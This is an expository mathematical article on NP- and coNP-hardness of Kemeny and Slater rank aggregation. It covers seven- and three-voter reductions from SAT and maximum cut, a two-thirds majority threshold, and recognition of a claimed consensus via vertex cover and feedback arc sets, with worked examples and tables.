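Every clause of the formula must have two or three literals. Every variable must occur in exactly one three-literal clause, exactly once unnegated in a two-literal clause, and exactly once negated in a two-literal clause. Satisfiability remains NP-complete for such formulas. To prove this, we start with a formula whose clauses each contain three different variables. We can assume that every variable occurs at least twice, since one that occurs only once can be set to satisfy its clause. We replace the *L* occurrences of each variable *v* with new variables *v*₁, …, *v*_*L*, and add the two-literal clauses "not *v*₁ or *v*₂", "not *v*₂ or *v*₃", up to "not *v*_*L* or *v*₁". If any of the new variables is true, the next one in this cycle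 must also be true, so they all have the same value. The target in Conitzer's reduction is then to satisfy all the clauses.

In Conitzer's version of the gadget, a clause candidate beats *b* and loses to *d* if the variable occurs in its clause, negated or not. Bachmeier and colleagues swap these two blocks for negated variables, so that the clause candidate beats *d* and loses to *b*, but this does not change the score. A clause candidate placed directly after *b* now agrees with three blocks instead of one, but it could already agree with three by going above or below the whole gadget. It still agrees with four only in a gadget that starts with −*x*.

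Without the swap, votes 6 and 7 would fail for a variable with three occurrences. Its three two-literal clauses *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ would form a ring with the *b*-blocks of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Both votes would have to rank each clause candidate above two of the blocks. They would have to disagree about the third block, so one of them would have to rank it above the clause candidate. A single vote can do this for only one of the three clauses. If it ranked the block of *v*₃ above *c*₁ and the block of *v*₁ above *c*₂, it would contain a cycle, because *c*₁ has to be above the block of *v*₁ and *c*₂ above the block of *v*₃. Two votes can therefore do this for only two of the three clauses.

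With the swap, the corrections are as follows.

| Votes | What both voters in the pair agree on |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | every clause candidate above *a*, +*x* and −*x* of every variable |
| 4 and 5 | −*x* above *a* in every gadget; the block of each literal above its two-literal clause; each three-literal clause above *b* of its unnegated variables and *d* of its negated ones |
| 6 and 7 | each two-literal clause above *b* of its unnegated variable and *d* of its negated one; the block of each literal above its three-literal clause |

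The next table adds up the margins of a two-literal clause candidate over the six blocks of a variable *x* that occurs unnegated in the clause.

| Votes | *a* | +*x* | −*x* | *b* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| total | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

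The clause candidate beats *a*, −*x* and *b* and loses to the rest, as Conitzer's gadget requires. For a three-literal clause, votes 4 and 5 trade places with votes 6 and 7.

For each row of the table of corrections, we still need to check that two voters can agree on exactly the arcs in that row. The restriction on the formula breaks the arcs for votes 4 to 7 into small pieces that share no candidates, apart from the blocks moving as units. One voter lists the pieces in some order, with all unused candidates at the end. The other reverses the order of the pieces, puts the unused candidates first in reverse order, and reverses the order inside every block.

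Most pieces are stars, in which a clause candidate is above or below two or three blocks. The exception is the chain that the clause "*x* or not *y*" gives in votes 4 and 5, where +*x* and −*y* are above the clause candidate *c*, and −*y* is also above the block *a* of its own gadget. Bachmeier and colleagues describe this chain as a set of stars too, which is not quite right, but two votes can still produce it. On a 2016 poster, Peters gives the orders +*x*, −*y*, *c*, *a* and −*y*, *a*, +*x*, *c*, which agree only on the three required arcs.

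The seven votes together produce the tournament with a margin of 1 on every pair (4 votes to 3), so the Kemeny and Slater rules agree. Both score problems are therefore NP-complete for seven voters and for every larger odd number.

The new method needs far fewer voters than correcting one arc at a time. For example, a formula with ten three-literal clauses becomes one with 30 variables and 40 clauses. Conitzer's bound then gives blocks of 8,801 candidates, and the resulting tournament has 1,584,220 candidates. For this tournament, the new method needs seven voters instead of about 4.7 billion.

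Bachmeier and colleagues also used correcting pairs for other voting rules. For example, they showed that winners are hard to determine with eight voters under ranked pairs, a rule that accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would close a cycle. For the Kemeny rule, the method worked only down to seven voters. Peters reports that it seemed unable to handle even five voters, and that three voters cannot produce some of Conitzer's tournaments at all, so the cases of three and five voters needed a different tournament.

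## Hardness with three voters

In 2001, Dwork and colleagues proved that the Kemeny score problem is NP-hard for four voters and asked whether three voters are enough for NP-hardness. The question stayed open for 25 years. Every odd number of voters from three upwards was also open until 2016, when Peters's poster on seven voters left only three and five. Two independent proofs settled both cases in July 2026. Peters published one on 28 July, when Madarasi had essentially finished writing up the other.

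GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model made by OpenAI, found the reduction in Peters's paper. Peters then simplified it, partly with help from Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. A formalisation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirms that the reduction is correct. Madarasi used OpenAI's models only for literature search, editing and informal proof checking.

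### Two best orders for six blocks

Peters's reduction starts from maximum cut. A cut divides the vertices of an undirected graph into two sides, and its size is the number of edges with one end on each side. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least *k* is NP-complete.

Maximum cut is a special case of MAX-SAT. Each vertex gets a variable that is true if the vertex is on the left, and each edge gets the two clauses "at least one end is on the left" and "at least one end is on the right". A cut edge satisfies both clauses, and any other edge satisfies exactly one. Peters's reduction, like Conitzer's, has a gadget of six blocks for each variable and a single candidate for each clause, but it uses different arcs, which three votes can produce.

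We number the vertices from 1 to *p* and define the length of an edge from *i* to *j*, with *i* < *j*, as *d* = *j* − *i*. Peters requires every edge to have length at least 6 and *i* + *j* to be even. We can put any graph in this form by numbering its vertices 1, 7, 13 and so on, and adding isolated vertices at the numbers in between. Isolated vertices do not affect the size of a cut.

The gadget of each vertex consists of blocks *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E* and *F*, each with *M* candidates. Each block beats every later block, except that *D* beats *A*, *E* beats *B*, and *F* beats *C*. Every candidate in a gadget beats every candidate in higher-numbered gadgets.

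The order *ABCDEF* makes only the three exceptions backward. No order has fewer than three backward arcs between blocks, because the gadget contains three cycles that share no arc:

*D* → *A* → *B* → *D*, *E* → *B* → *C* → *E*, *F* → *C* → *D* → *F*.

It also contains a second set of three cycles that share no arc with each other:

*D* → *A* → *C* → *D*, *E* → *B* → *D* → *E*, *F* → *C* → *E* → *F*.

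An order with exactly three backward arcs has one in each cycle of the first set and one in each cycle of the second. Those three arcs must therefore be among the six that lie in a cycle from each set.

| Arc | Cycle in the first set | Cycle in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| *D* → *A* | *DAB* | *DAC* |
| *B* → *D* | *DAB* | *EBD* |
| *E* → *B* | *EBC* | *EBD* |
| *C* → *E* | *EBC* | *FCE* |
| *F* → *C* | *FCD* | *FCE* |
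| *C* → *D* | *FCD* | *DAC* |

Each row shares a cycle with the next, and the last row shares one with the first. Three rows that cover every cycle exactly once therefore cannot include two neighbours, so they are either rows 1, 3 and 5 or rows 2, 4 and 6. Reversing the arcs in the first set gives the order *ABCDEF*, and reversing those in the second gives *DAEBFC*. The other 718 orders have at least four backward arcs, which a computer can also confirm by checking them all.

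A vertex is on the left side of the cut if its gadget has the order *ABCDEF* and on the right if it has the order *DAEBFC*.

### Two candidates for each edge

Each edge gets two single candidates, ℓ and *r*. Let *h* = (*i* + *j*)/2 be the midpoint of the edge, which is a whole number because *i* + *j* is even. The next table lists the blocks that beat each candidate, and the candidate beats all the other blocks.

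| Gadget | Blocks that beat ℓ | Blocks that beat *r* |
|---|---|---|
| before *i* | all | all |
| *i* | *A* | *A*, *B*, *E*, *F* |
| between *i* and *h* | none | none |
| *h* | *B*, *D*, *F* | *B*, *D*, *F* |
| between *h* and *j* | all | all |
| *j* | *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, *E* | *C*, *D* |
| after *j* | none | none |

Moving an edge candidate down past a block removes *M* backward arcs if the block beats the candidate and adds *M* if it does not. The cost of a position therefore falls on the way down to gadget *i*, rises towards the midpoint, falls again towards gadget *j* and rises after that. For an edge from 1 to 7, the costs in units of *M* are:

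| Position | Cost of ℓ | Cost of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| above gadget 1 | 21 | 21 |
| best position at gadget 1 | 20 (left) or 21 (right) | 19 (left) or 18 (right) |
| between gadgets 1 and 2 | 25 | 19 |
| between gadgets 2 and 3 | 31 | 25 |
| between gadgets 3 and 4 | 37 | 31 |
| between gadgets 4 and 5 | 37 | 31 |
| between gadgets 5 and 6 | 31 | 25 |
| between gadgets 6 and 7 | 25 | 19 |
| best position at gadget 7 | 20 (left) or 21 (right) | 19 (left) or 18 (right) |
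| below gadget 7 | 21 | 21 |

The candidates ℓ and *r* both have their best positions at the two ends of the edge, and the number of blocks they disagree with there depends on the order of the gadget. In gadget *i*, the order *ABCDEF* lets ℓ go directly after *A*, where it agrees with all six blocks. In the order *DAEBFC*, *D* comes before *A*, so ℓ disagrees with at least one block wherever it goes. Candidate *r* has fewer disagreements in *DAEBFC*, where it can go directly before *C* and disagree only with *D*, than in *ABCDEF*, where it disagrees with at least two blocks. The same counts hold in gadget *j*.

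The remaining gadgets add the same fixed amount at both ends. If ℓ is in gadget *i*, it disagrees with three blocks at the midpoint, with all six in each of the *d*/2 − 1 gadgets between *h* and *j*, and with five in gadget *j*, for a total of 3*d* + 2 blocks. The total for *r* is 3*d* − 1, because *r* disagrees with only two blocks in gadget *j*.

| Ends of the edge | Cost of ℓ | Cost of *r* | Total |
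|---|---|---|---|
| one left, one right | (3*d* + 2)*M* | 3*dM* | (6*d* + 2)*M* |
| both left | (3*d* + 2)*M* | (3*d* + 1)*M* | (6*d* + 3)*M* |
| both right | (3*d* + 3)*M* | 3*dM* | (6*d* + 3)*M* |

A cut edge thus saves exactly *M* backward arcs.

The minimum length keeps the edge candidates away from the midpoint. On an edge of length 2, the midpoint gadget would come directly after gadget *i*. If both ends were on the left and the midpoint on the right, *r* could go inside the midpoint gadget with a penalty of 6*M*, the same as if the edge were cut. With a length of at least 6, two whole gadgets separate the midpoint from each end, so the penalty is too high at every position there.

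### The target score

As in Conitzer's reduction, *M* has to be large enough to keep the different kinds of arcs on separate scales. Any *M* greater than *p*⁴ will do. The graph has a cut of size at least *k* exactly when some ranking has at most

$$3pM^2 + \sum_{e}(6d_e+3)\,M - kM + p^4$$

backward arcs, where *d*ₑ is the length of edge *e*.

A cut of that size gives a ranking that places the gadgets in numerical order, orders each gadget according to its vertex's side of the cut, and puts every edge candidate in its best position. The first three terms cover all the arcs that involve a block. The edge candidates form fewer than *p*⁴ pairs, so the last term covers the arcs among them even if they are all backward.

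For the converse, take a ranking with the fewest backward arcs. By the lemma on blocks, we can assume that it keeps every block together. If it put two gadgets in the wrong order, mixed them, or had a fourth backward arc between the blocks of one gadget, it would have at least (3*p* + 1)*M*² backward arcs. This would exceed the target, because the sum of the 6*d*ₑ + 3 is less than *p*⁴ and therefore less than *M*. So every gadget is in one of its two best orders, and the ranking defines a cut. If the cut had only *k* − 1 edges, the ranking would have at least *M* more backward arcs than the first three terms of the target allow. The last term adds only *p*⁴, which is less than *M*, so the ranking would still exceed the target.

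### The three votes

The three votes *AEFBCD*, *BDFACE* and *CDEABF* on the six blocks produce the gadget. The voters split 2 to 1 on each of the 15 pairs of blocks. For example, the second and third voters rank *D* above *A*, and the first and third rank *A* above *B*.

The first and third voters list the gadgets from 1 to *p*, each in the order just given, and the second voter lists them from *p* to 1. Inside the blocks, the third voter reverses the order that the other two use. It remains to insert the edge candidates:

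- In the first vote they go into gadget *i*, which becomes *A* ℓ *E F B* *r* *C D*.
- In the second vote they go into gadget *h*, both of them between *BDF* and *ACE*.
- In the third vote they go into gadget *j*, which becomes *C D* *r* *E A B* ℓ *F*.

Each entry in the next table gives the position of the edge candidates relative to a gadget.

| Gadget | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
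| before *i* | below | above | below | gadget wins |
| *i* | inside | above | below | as in vote 1 |
| between *i* and *h* | above | above | below | edge candidates win |
| *h* | above | inside | below | as in vote 2 |
| between *h* and *j* | above | below | below | gadget wins |
| *j* | above | below | inside | as in vote 3 |
| after *j* | above | below | above | edge candidates win |

In each of the gadgets *i*, *h* and *j*, two votes cancel and the third decides which blocks beat the edge candidates. Three voters can produce such detailed results because each voter specifies the arcs at only one point of every edge.

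The arcs among edge candidates can point either way, but the voters must not be unanimous on any pair of these candidates, since that would give the pair a margin of 3. Votes 1 and 3 rank the two candidates of a single edge in opposite orders. If all three voters ranked a candidate of one edge above a candidate of another, votes 1 and 3 would imply that neither end of the first edge has a higher number than the corresponding end of the second. Since the edges are different, the first would have the lower midpoint. But the second voter lists the gadgets in reverse and would therefore rank the first edge's candidate below the second's, which is a contradiction.

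Every pair of candidates therefore splits the voters 2 to 1, so the Kemeny and Slater rules produce the same rankings, and both score problems are NP-complete for three voters.

### One edge and 100,886 candidates

A graph with a single edge from 1 to 7 needs seven gadgets, five of them for isolated vertices. Since 7⁴ = 2,401, we can take *M* = 2,402. The 42 blocks of *M* candidates each, plus the two edge candidates, give 100,886 candidates in total.

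ℓ and *r* add 38*M* = 91,276 backward arcs if vertices 1 and 7 are on different sides, and at least 39*M* = 93,678 if they are on the same side. The gadgets themselves add at least 21*M*² = 121,161,684.

| | Backward arcs |
|---|---|
| best ranking with the edge cut | 121,252,960 |
| target for *k* = 1 | 121,255,361 |
| best possible with the edge not cut | 121,255,362 |

With the smallest permitted *M*, a ranking that does not cut the edge misses the target by one arc.

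The number of candidates grows roughly like 6*p*⁵, so the reduction is polynomial, but the elections are very large. For the Petersen graph, the isolated vertices raise *p* from 10 to 55, and the election has about three billion candidates. Much of this size comes from using *p*⁴ as a general bound. The Petersen graph's 30 edge candidates form only 435 pairs, and with 435 in place of *p*⁴ in the target, blocks of 5,000 candidates would be enough. The election would still have 1.65 million candidates.

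### Madarasi's reduction

Madarasi's proof has a very similar design. It also starts from maximum cut, gives each vertex six blocks with exactly two best orders, and uses one voter who lists the vertices in reverse and places each edge candidate near the midpoint of its edge. The voters again split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates. The main difference is how the score measures the cut.

Madarasi uses graphs in which every vertex has exactly four edges. Let *X* be the set of vertices on one side, and let *e*(*X*) be the number of edges with both ends in *X*. Counting four edges for each vertex in *X* counts every edge inside *X* twice, so the size of the cut is

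$$\mathrm{cut}(X) = 4|X| - 2e(X).$$

The score therefore only has to include a reward for each vertex in *X* and a penalty for each edge inside *X*. The blocks provide the reward. If each block is treated as a single candidate, the gadget's three votes are 123456, 632541 and 452163. Its two best orders are 234516, with backward arcs 1 → 3 and 6 → 3, and 245163, with backward arcs 3 → 4 and 3 → 5. Every block has *M* candidates except block 1, which has *M* + 2. Only the first order has a backward arc involving block 1, so its score is 2*M* higher than that of the second. Using the second order for the vertices in *X* lowers the total score by 2*M* per vertex.

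A single candidate per edge provides the penalty. It has a good position at either end of the edge, which becomes worse by *M* if that end is in *X*. The candidate can use the better end, so it pays the extra *M* only if both ends are in *X*. Apart from a constant β and a small error, the number of backward arcs is then

$$\beta - 2M|X| + M e(X) \;=\; \beta - \frac{M}{2}\,\mathrm{cut}(X).$$

The error comes from the two extra candidates in each block 1 and from the arcs among edge candidates. With *M* = 4(3*p* + 1)², the error is less than *M*/2, the amount by which one more cut edge lowers the score. The optimal score therefore determines the size of the largest cut exactly, and Madarasi shows how to recover a largest cut from any consensus in polynomial time.

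Madarasi adds six padding blocks after the six blocks of each vertex. This padding leaves room for a midpoint even between neighbouring vertices, so the edges can have any length.

Maximum cut remains NP-complete for graphs with four edges at every vertex. Madarasi shows this by taking two copies of a graph with three edges at every vertex, a case already known to be hard, and joining each vertex to its twin. If the second copy uses the same cut as the first with the sides swapped, every joining edge is cut, so the largest cut of the new graph is twice that of the original plus the number of original vertices. For the Petersen graph, which has 10 vertices and a largest cut of 12 edges, this gives 2 × 12 + 10 = 34.

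The doubled Petersen graph has 20 vertices and 40 edges, so *M* is 14,884 and the election has 3,572,240 candidates. In general, the number of candidates grows as *p*³.

### Majorities of up to two thirds

In both constructions, every majority consists of exactly two thirds of the voters. Madarasi shows that this is the largest majority for which the problem can be hard. For a fixed number of voters *q*, if profiles are required to have at least *s* voters on the winning side of every pair, where *s* ≥ *q*/2, the score problem is NP-complete when 3*s* ≤ 2*q* and solvable in polynomial time when 3*s* > 2*q*.

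The easy half follows from counting votes around a cycle. If 3*s* > 2*q*, every majority is larger than two thirds, so there are no ties and the majority graph is a tournament. Suppose it contains a 3-cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → *a*. At least *s* voters agree with each arc, which makes at least 3*s* agreements in total. But a ranking has no cycles, so each voter agrees with at most two of the arcs, which makes at most 2*q* agreements. This contradicts 3*s* > 2*q*, so the tournament has no 3-cycle.

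If the majority graph has no 3-cycle, it has no cycle at all. Otherwise, a shortest cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → … → *a* would have more than three vertices, and there would be an arc between *a* and *c*. An arc from *c* to *a* would close a 3-cycle, and an arc from *a* to *c* would give a shorter cycle that skips *b*. Both are impossible, so the majority graph is an order, and this order is the only Kemeny consensus.

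For the hard half, first suppose that *s* is more than half of *q*. Take a hard profile with three voters, copy each vote 2*s* − *q* times and add 2*q* − 3*s* pairs of opposite votes. The number of voters is then

$$3(2s-q) + 2(2q-3s) = q,$$

and each winning side has 2(2*s* − *q*) + (2*q* − 3*s*) = *s* of them. Neither step changes which rankings are best. The condition 3*s* ≤ 2*q* is needed because the number of opposite pairs cannot be negative. If *s* is exactly half of *q*, ties are allowed, and the problem is hard by the reduction for four voters, with opposite pairs added if *q* is larger.

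| Voters | Hard if every winning side has at least | Easy if every winning side has at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 (ties allowed) | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 66 | 67 |

With 100 voters, the problem is NP-complete even if every majority is 66 to 34, but if every majority is 67 to 33, the pairwise results already form a ranking. It was already known that majorities above two thirds cannot form cycles. Madarasi shows that the problem remains hard right up to this limit. However, the easy case requires every pair to have a majority above two thirds, so one close pair among thousands is enough to rule it out.

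The rule also explains why the reductions for four voters rely on ties. Without ties, every majority among four voters is at least 3 to 1, which is more than two thirds of the voters. With three or more voters, ruling out ties makes the problem easy only when there are exactly four.

If ties are allowed, the Kemeny score problem is easy for one or two voters and NP-complete for every fixed number of voters from three upwards. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the three-voter result to every larger odd number, and earlier proofs had covered the larger even numbers. Madarasi also adapts the construction to recognising a consensus and to the winner problem, with the same two-thirds limit.

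### Minimising the largest distance

The three-voter result also settles the complexity of some related rules. One of them chooses a ranking that minimises the largest distance to any voter. In 2009, Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng corrected the four-voter proof for the Kemeny rule and showed in the same paper that finding such a ranking is also NP-hard for four voters. Their construction works for three voters as well.

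Start with three votes π₁, π₂ and π₃ whose lowest possible total distance is *K*. Make three copies of the set of candidates. Each new voter ranks the first copy above the second and the second above the third, using these votes inside the copies:

| New voter | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ |
| 2 | π₂ | π₃ | π₁ |
| 3 | π₃ | π₁ | π₂ |

Each copy contains all three original votes, so it adds at least *K* to the total distance of any ranking. The total over the three copies is at least 3*K*, so some voter is at a distance of at least *K*. Ranking each copy by the same consensus of the original votes puts every voter at a distance of exactly *K*, because each voter uses every original vote once. The smallest possible value of the largest distance is therefore *K*, which is hard to compute. The same construction works for the rule that minimises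 the sum of squared distances, where the minimum sum is 3*K*².

The new voters agree on every pair of candidates from different copies. Madarasi removes this unanimity by using six copies in three different orders, so that every pair again splits 2 to 1. Any two of the three votes then differ on exactly two thirds of the pairs. Three votes cannot all be further apart than that, because each pair of candidates adds at most 2 to the sum of their three distances. The problem thus remains NP-hard even when the three votes are equally far apart.

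## Recognising a claimed consensus when majority ties are allowed

The reductions so far all produce a profile and a target number, and the problem is to decide whether some ranking has a score of at most that number. The input to consensus recognition is a profile and one ranking, with no target number. A reduction to this problem must therefore construct a ranking too, and this ranking must be a consensus exactly when the answer to the source question is "yes".

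Hudry conjectured in *Complexity of computing median linear orders and variants* (2013) that recognition is coNP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved this using the constructions of Karp and McGarvey from the first hardness proof for the score. Unlike the earlier proof, theirs translates a claimed solution along with the graph.

### Short refutations, but no short proofs

Recognition is in coNP because a single better ranking refutes a false claim. Madarasi makes the same argument for the stricter claim that a ranking is the *only* consensus. Any other ranking that is at least as good refutes that claim.

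Suppose that true claims that a ranking is a consensus also had short proofs. Then we could prove that every ranking of a profile has a score above *k* by giving a consensus, the short proof that it is one, and its score. Deciding whether the lowest score exceeds *k* would therefore be in NP. But this is the score problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is coNP-complete, and if it were in NP, all of coNP would be too. Recognition is therefore not in NP unless NP equals coNP.

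Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra point out that this does not make recognition coNP-hard. Ladner's theorem of 1975 showed that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. Similarly, if NP and coNP differ, some problems in coNP are neither in NP nor coNP-complete. A natural candidate is graph non-isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs remain different however we relabel their vertices. It is in coNP because a relabelling that turns one graph into the other proves that the answer is no. In 2016 Babai found an algorithm for it that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra count this among the signs that the problem is easier than the natural coNP-complete ones.

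The argument about short proofs cannot serve as a reduction because it starts with a consensus. A proof may contain a consensus regardless of how long it took to find, but a reduction has to compute its output in polynomial time. It therefore needs a ranking that is easy to construct but whose optimality is hard to decide.

### Planting a solution that falls short by one

Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, faced the same difficulty with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Local search starts with some tour and repeatedly replaces it with a better one from a set of similar tours. To guarantee that it stops only at a shortest tour, the method must determine at every step whether the current tour is optimal. They proved that recognising a tour that is *not*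 optimal is NP-complete, so recognising an optimal one is coNP-complete.

They reduce from a variant of the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The input is a graph together with a Hamiltonian path, which visits every vertex once, and no edge joins the path's two ends. The question is whether the graph also has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The proof that the hint does not help starts with any directed graph and replaces each vertex with a group of six. A Hamiltonian cycle can cross a group in only two ways. After the first, it can follow any arc of the original graph to another group. After the second, it must go to the next group in a fixed numbering and cross that one the second way too. Crossing all the groups the second way, in numerical order, gives the Hamiltonian path used as the hint. A Hamiltonian cycle cannot use the second way even once, because it would get stuck at the last group, where no arc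 leads onwards after a crossing of this kind. It therefore crosses every group the first way and traces a Hamiltonian cycle of the original graph. A standard construction then turns the directed graph into an undirected one and keeps the path.

The last step turns the vertices into cities and sets the distance between two cities to 1 if they share an edge and 2 otherwise. With *n* cities, the known path has *n* − 1 edges of length 1, and returning to the start adds 2, so the tour has length *n* + 1. A shorter tour would have length *n* and use only edges of the graph. The known tour is therefore optimal exactly when the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle.

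The distance of 2 can also be made much larger, so that the known tour is either optimal or worse than the optimum by any chosen percentage. It is therefore hard even to tell an optimal tour from a very bad one. Bad claims are easier to detect under the Kemeny rule, because the approximation algorithm by Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy refutes every claim that is off by more than a chosen percentage, so only claims that are nearly right are hard to check.

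Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra start their own proof from minimum vertex cover recognition, the problem of deciding whether a given vertex cover is as small as possible. They credit Armstrong and Jacobson with proving in 2003 that this problem is coNP-complete, and that the MAX-SAT version, deciding whether a given assignment satisfies as many clauses as possible, is too.

A construction that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use for a harder problem also gives a short proof that recognising a minimum vertex cover is coNP-hard. Given a graph *G* and a number *k* of at least 2, it adds *k* − 1 new vertices with no edges among them and connects each to every vertex of *G*. The new vertices form an independent set, so the old vertices form a vertex cover. This cover is minimum exactly when no independent set has more than *k* − 1 vertices. Since an independent set cannot contain both old and new vertices,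 this happens exactly when *G* has no independent set of *k* vertices. The result follows because deciding whether *G* has such a set is NP-complete.

Both proofs build into the instance a known solution that misses the target by exactly one. In one proof, this is a tour of length *n* + 1 when the target is *n*, and in the other it is an independent set of size *k* − 1 when the target is *k*.

### From a cover to a ranking

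Let *X* be a claimed minimum vertex cover of a graph. In Karp's construction, the vertex arcs of *X*, which run from *v* to *v′*, form a feedback arc set of the same size as *X*. The smallest cover and the smallest feedback arc set also have the same size, so *X* is minimum exactly when its arc set is. Recognising a minimum feedback arc set is therefore coNP-hard.

The second step starts from the problem of deciding whether a set of arcs *F* is a minimum feedback arc set of a directed graph *D*. McGarvey's construction supplies two votes for each arc of *D*. For the ranking, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra remove *F* from *D* and order the vertices so that all remaining arcs point from higher-ranked to lower-ranked vertices. Repeatedly deleting a vertex with no incoming arc produces such an order.

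This works only if *F* is minimal, meaning that *F* breaks all cycles but no proper subset does. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger. Minimality is easy to test by removing *F*, checking that no cycle is left, and then putting back each arc of *F* on its own to check that it creates a cycle.

If *F* fails the test, it cannot be minimum, so the reduction has to produce a "no". Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra output something that is not an instance of the recognition problem, which counts as a "no". A real instance would also work, such as a single voter with the vote *ab* and the claimed ranking *ba*.

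Without the test, the reduction could wrongly change the answer from "no" to "yes". Take the cycle *a* → *b* → *c* → *d* → *a* from the eight-vote example, and let *F* contain the arcs *a* → *b* and *d* → *a*. Removing either arc alone breaks the cycle, so *F* is not minimum. The remaining arcs, *b* → *c* and *c* → *d*, both point down in the ranking *abcd*. But *abcd* is still a consensus, because *d* → *a* is the only arc that points backward in it.

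If *F* passes the test, every arc in *F* is backward in the constructed ranking, because otherwise the backward arcs would form a smaller feedback arc set within *F*. The ranking therefore has exactly *B* + 2|*F*| pairwise disagreements with the votes, where *B* is the sum of the minority counts, and it is a consensus exactly when *F* is a minimum feedback arc set. Because this is a many-one reduction, it proves Hudry's conjecture in a stronger form than a Turing reduction would.

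For example, we can use the whole chain to ask whether the Petersen graph has an independent set of five vertices. Adding four new vertices gives a graph with 14 vertices and 55 edges, which becomes an election with 28 candidates and 248 voters. The ten old vertices give the claimed ranking ten backward arcs and a cost of 46,768. This ranking is a consensus because the largest independent set of the Petersen graph has only four vertices. If we ask about four vertices instead, the election has 26 candidates and 206 voters. The claimed ranking then has a cost of 33,392 and is not a consensus, because the best ranking has a cost of 33,390.

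Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra warn that a hardness proof for a score problem does not usually extend to recognition this easily. It does here because the solutions correspond directly, with a cover giving a set of arcs and the arcs giving a ranking. Many reductions guarantee only that the two problems have the same yes-or-no answer.

All arcs in these elections have margin 2, so recognising a Slater consensus is also coNP-complete when ties are allowed. Placing a midpoint on every arc, as Dwork and colleagues did for the score problem, allows the number of voters to be fixed at four. Replacing each arc in *F* with its first half carries the solution across. Madarasi also lists recognition with four voters and ties as coNP-complete.

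### A false claim that no single move improves

The smallest interesting example is the claim that {*a*, *c*} is a minimum vertex cover of the path with edges *ab* and *bc*. This set is a minimal cover, because removing either vertex leaves an edge uncovered, but it is not minimum, because *b* alone covers both edges.

Karp's construction gives six candidates and seven arcs, and McGarvey's gives 14 votes. Removing the arcs *a* → *a′* and *c* → *c′* leaves *a′* and *c′* without incoming arcs, so they come first, and the claimed consensus is *a′ c′ b b′ a c*. The cover {*b*} gives the ranking *b′ a a′ c c′ b* in the same way.

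The two votes for an arc agree only on that arc and disagree on the other 14 pairs of candidates. Their distances to any ranking therefore add up to 14 if the arc is forward and 16 if it is backward.

| Arc | First vote | Second vote | Combined distance to *a′ c′ b b′ a c* | Combined distance to *b′ a a′ c c′ b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *a′* | *a a′ b b′ c c′* | *c′ c b′ b a a′* | 16 | 14 |
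| *b* → *b′* | *b b′ a a′ c c′* | *c′ c a′ a b b′* | 14 | 16 |
| *c* → *c′* | *c c′ a a′ b b′* | *b′ b a′ a c c′* | 16 | 14 |
| *a′* → *b* | *a′ b a b′ c c′* | *c′ c b′ a a′ b* | 14 | 14 |
| *b′* → *a* | *b′ a a′ b c c′* | *c′ c b a′ b′ a* | 14 | 14 |
| *b′* → *c* | *b′ c a a′ b c′* | *c′ b a′ a b′ c* | 14 | 14 |
| *c′* → *b* | *c′ b a a′ b′ c* | *c b′ a′ a c′ b* | 14 | 14 |
| total | | | 102 | 100 |

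The second ranking is better, so the claim is false. Yet moving a single candidate to another position in the claimed ranking never improves it. Candidates *b* and *b′* have no backward arcs, so moving them cannot remove any. Moving *a′* below *a* corrects the arc *a* → *a′*, but it also puts *a′* below *b*, which makes *a′* → *b* backward. Moving *a* above *a′* also puts *a* above *b′*, which makes *b′* → *a* backward. The same happens with *c* and *c′*.

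Moving two candidates is not enough either. The graph has two cycles, one through *a* and one through *c*, which share only the arc *b* → *b′*. A ranking with cost 100 has a single backward arc, which must be *b* → *b′* to break both cycles. Such a ranking has *b′* at the top and *b* at the bottom, with *a* above *a′* and *c* above *c′*. The claimed ranking has all three pairs the other way round, so at least one candidate from each pair has to move. Three moves are enough if *a* goes to the top, *c* goes directly below it, and *b′* then goes above both. The cost stays at 102 after the first two moves and falls to 100 with the third.

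If the graph also had an edge between *a* and *c*, the same claim would be true. The path would become a triangle, whose edges take two vertices to cover, and the election would have 18 votes. The ranking *a′ c′ b b′ a c* would still have two backward arcs, giving it a Kemeny score of 130, but no ranking would have fewer backward arcs.

The gap in backward arcs between a false claim and the optimum can also be much larger. If *b* is connected to 100 vertices instead of two, the election has 202 candidates and 602 voters. The ranking based on the false claim that these 100 vertices form a minimum cover has 100 backward arcs, while an optimal ranking has one, and still no single move improves it. The total distances are very close, however, at 6,110,500 for the claimed ranking and 6,110,302 for the optimal one.

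Unless P equals NP, for every fixed number *k* there are rankings that are not a consensus but cannot be improved by moving up to *k* candidates. An algorithm can try all such moves in polynomial time, since there are at most *m*^(2*k*) of them. If some *k* were always enough to expose a false claim, recognition would therefore be in P, which would imply that P equals NP.

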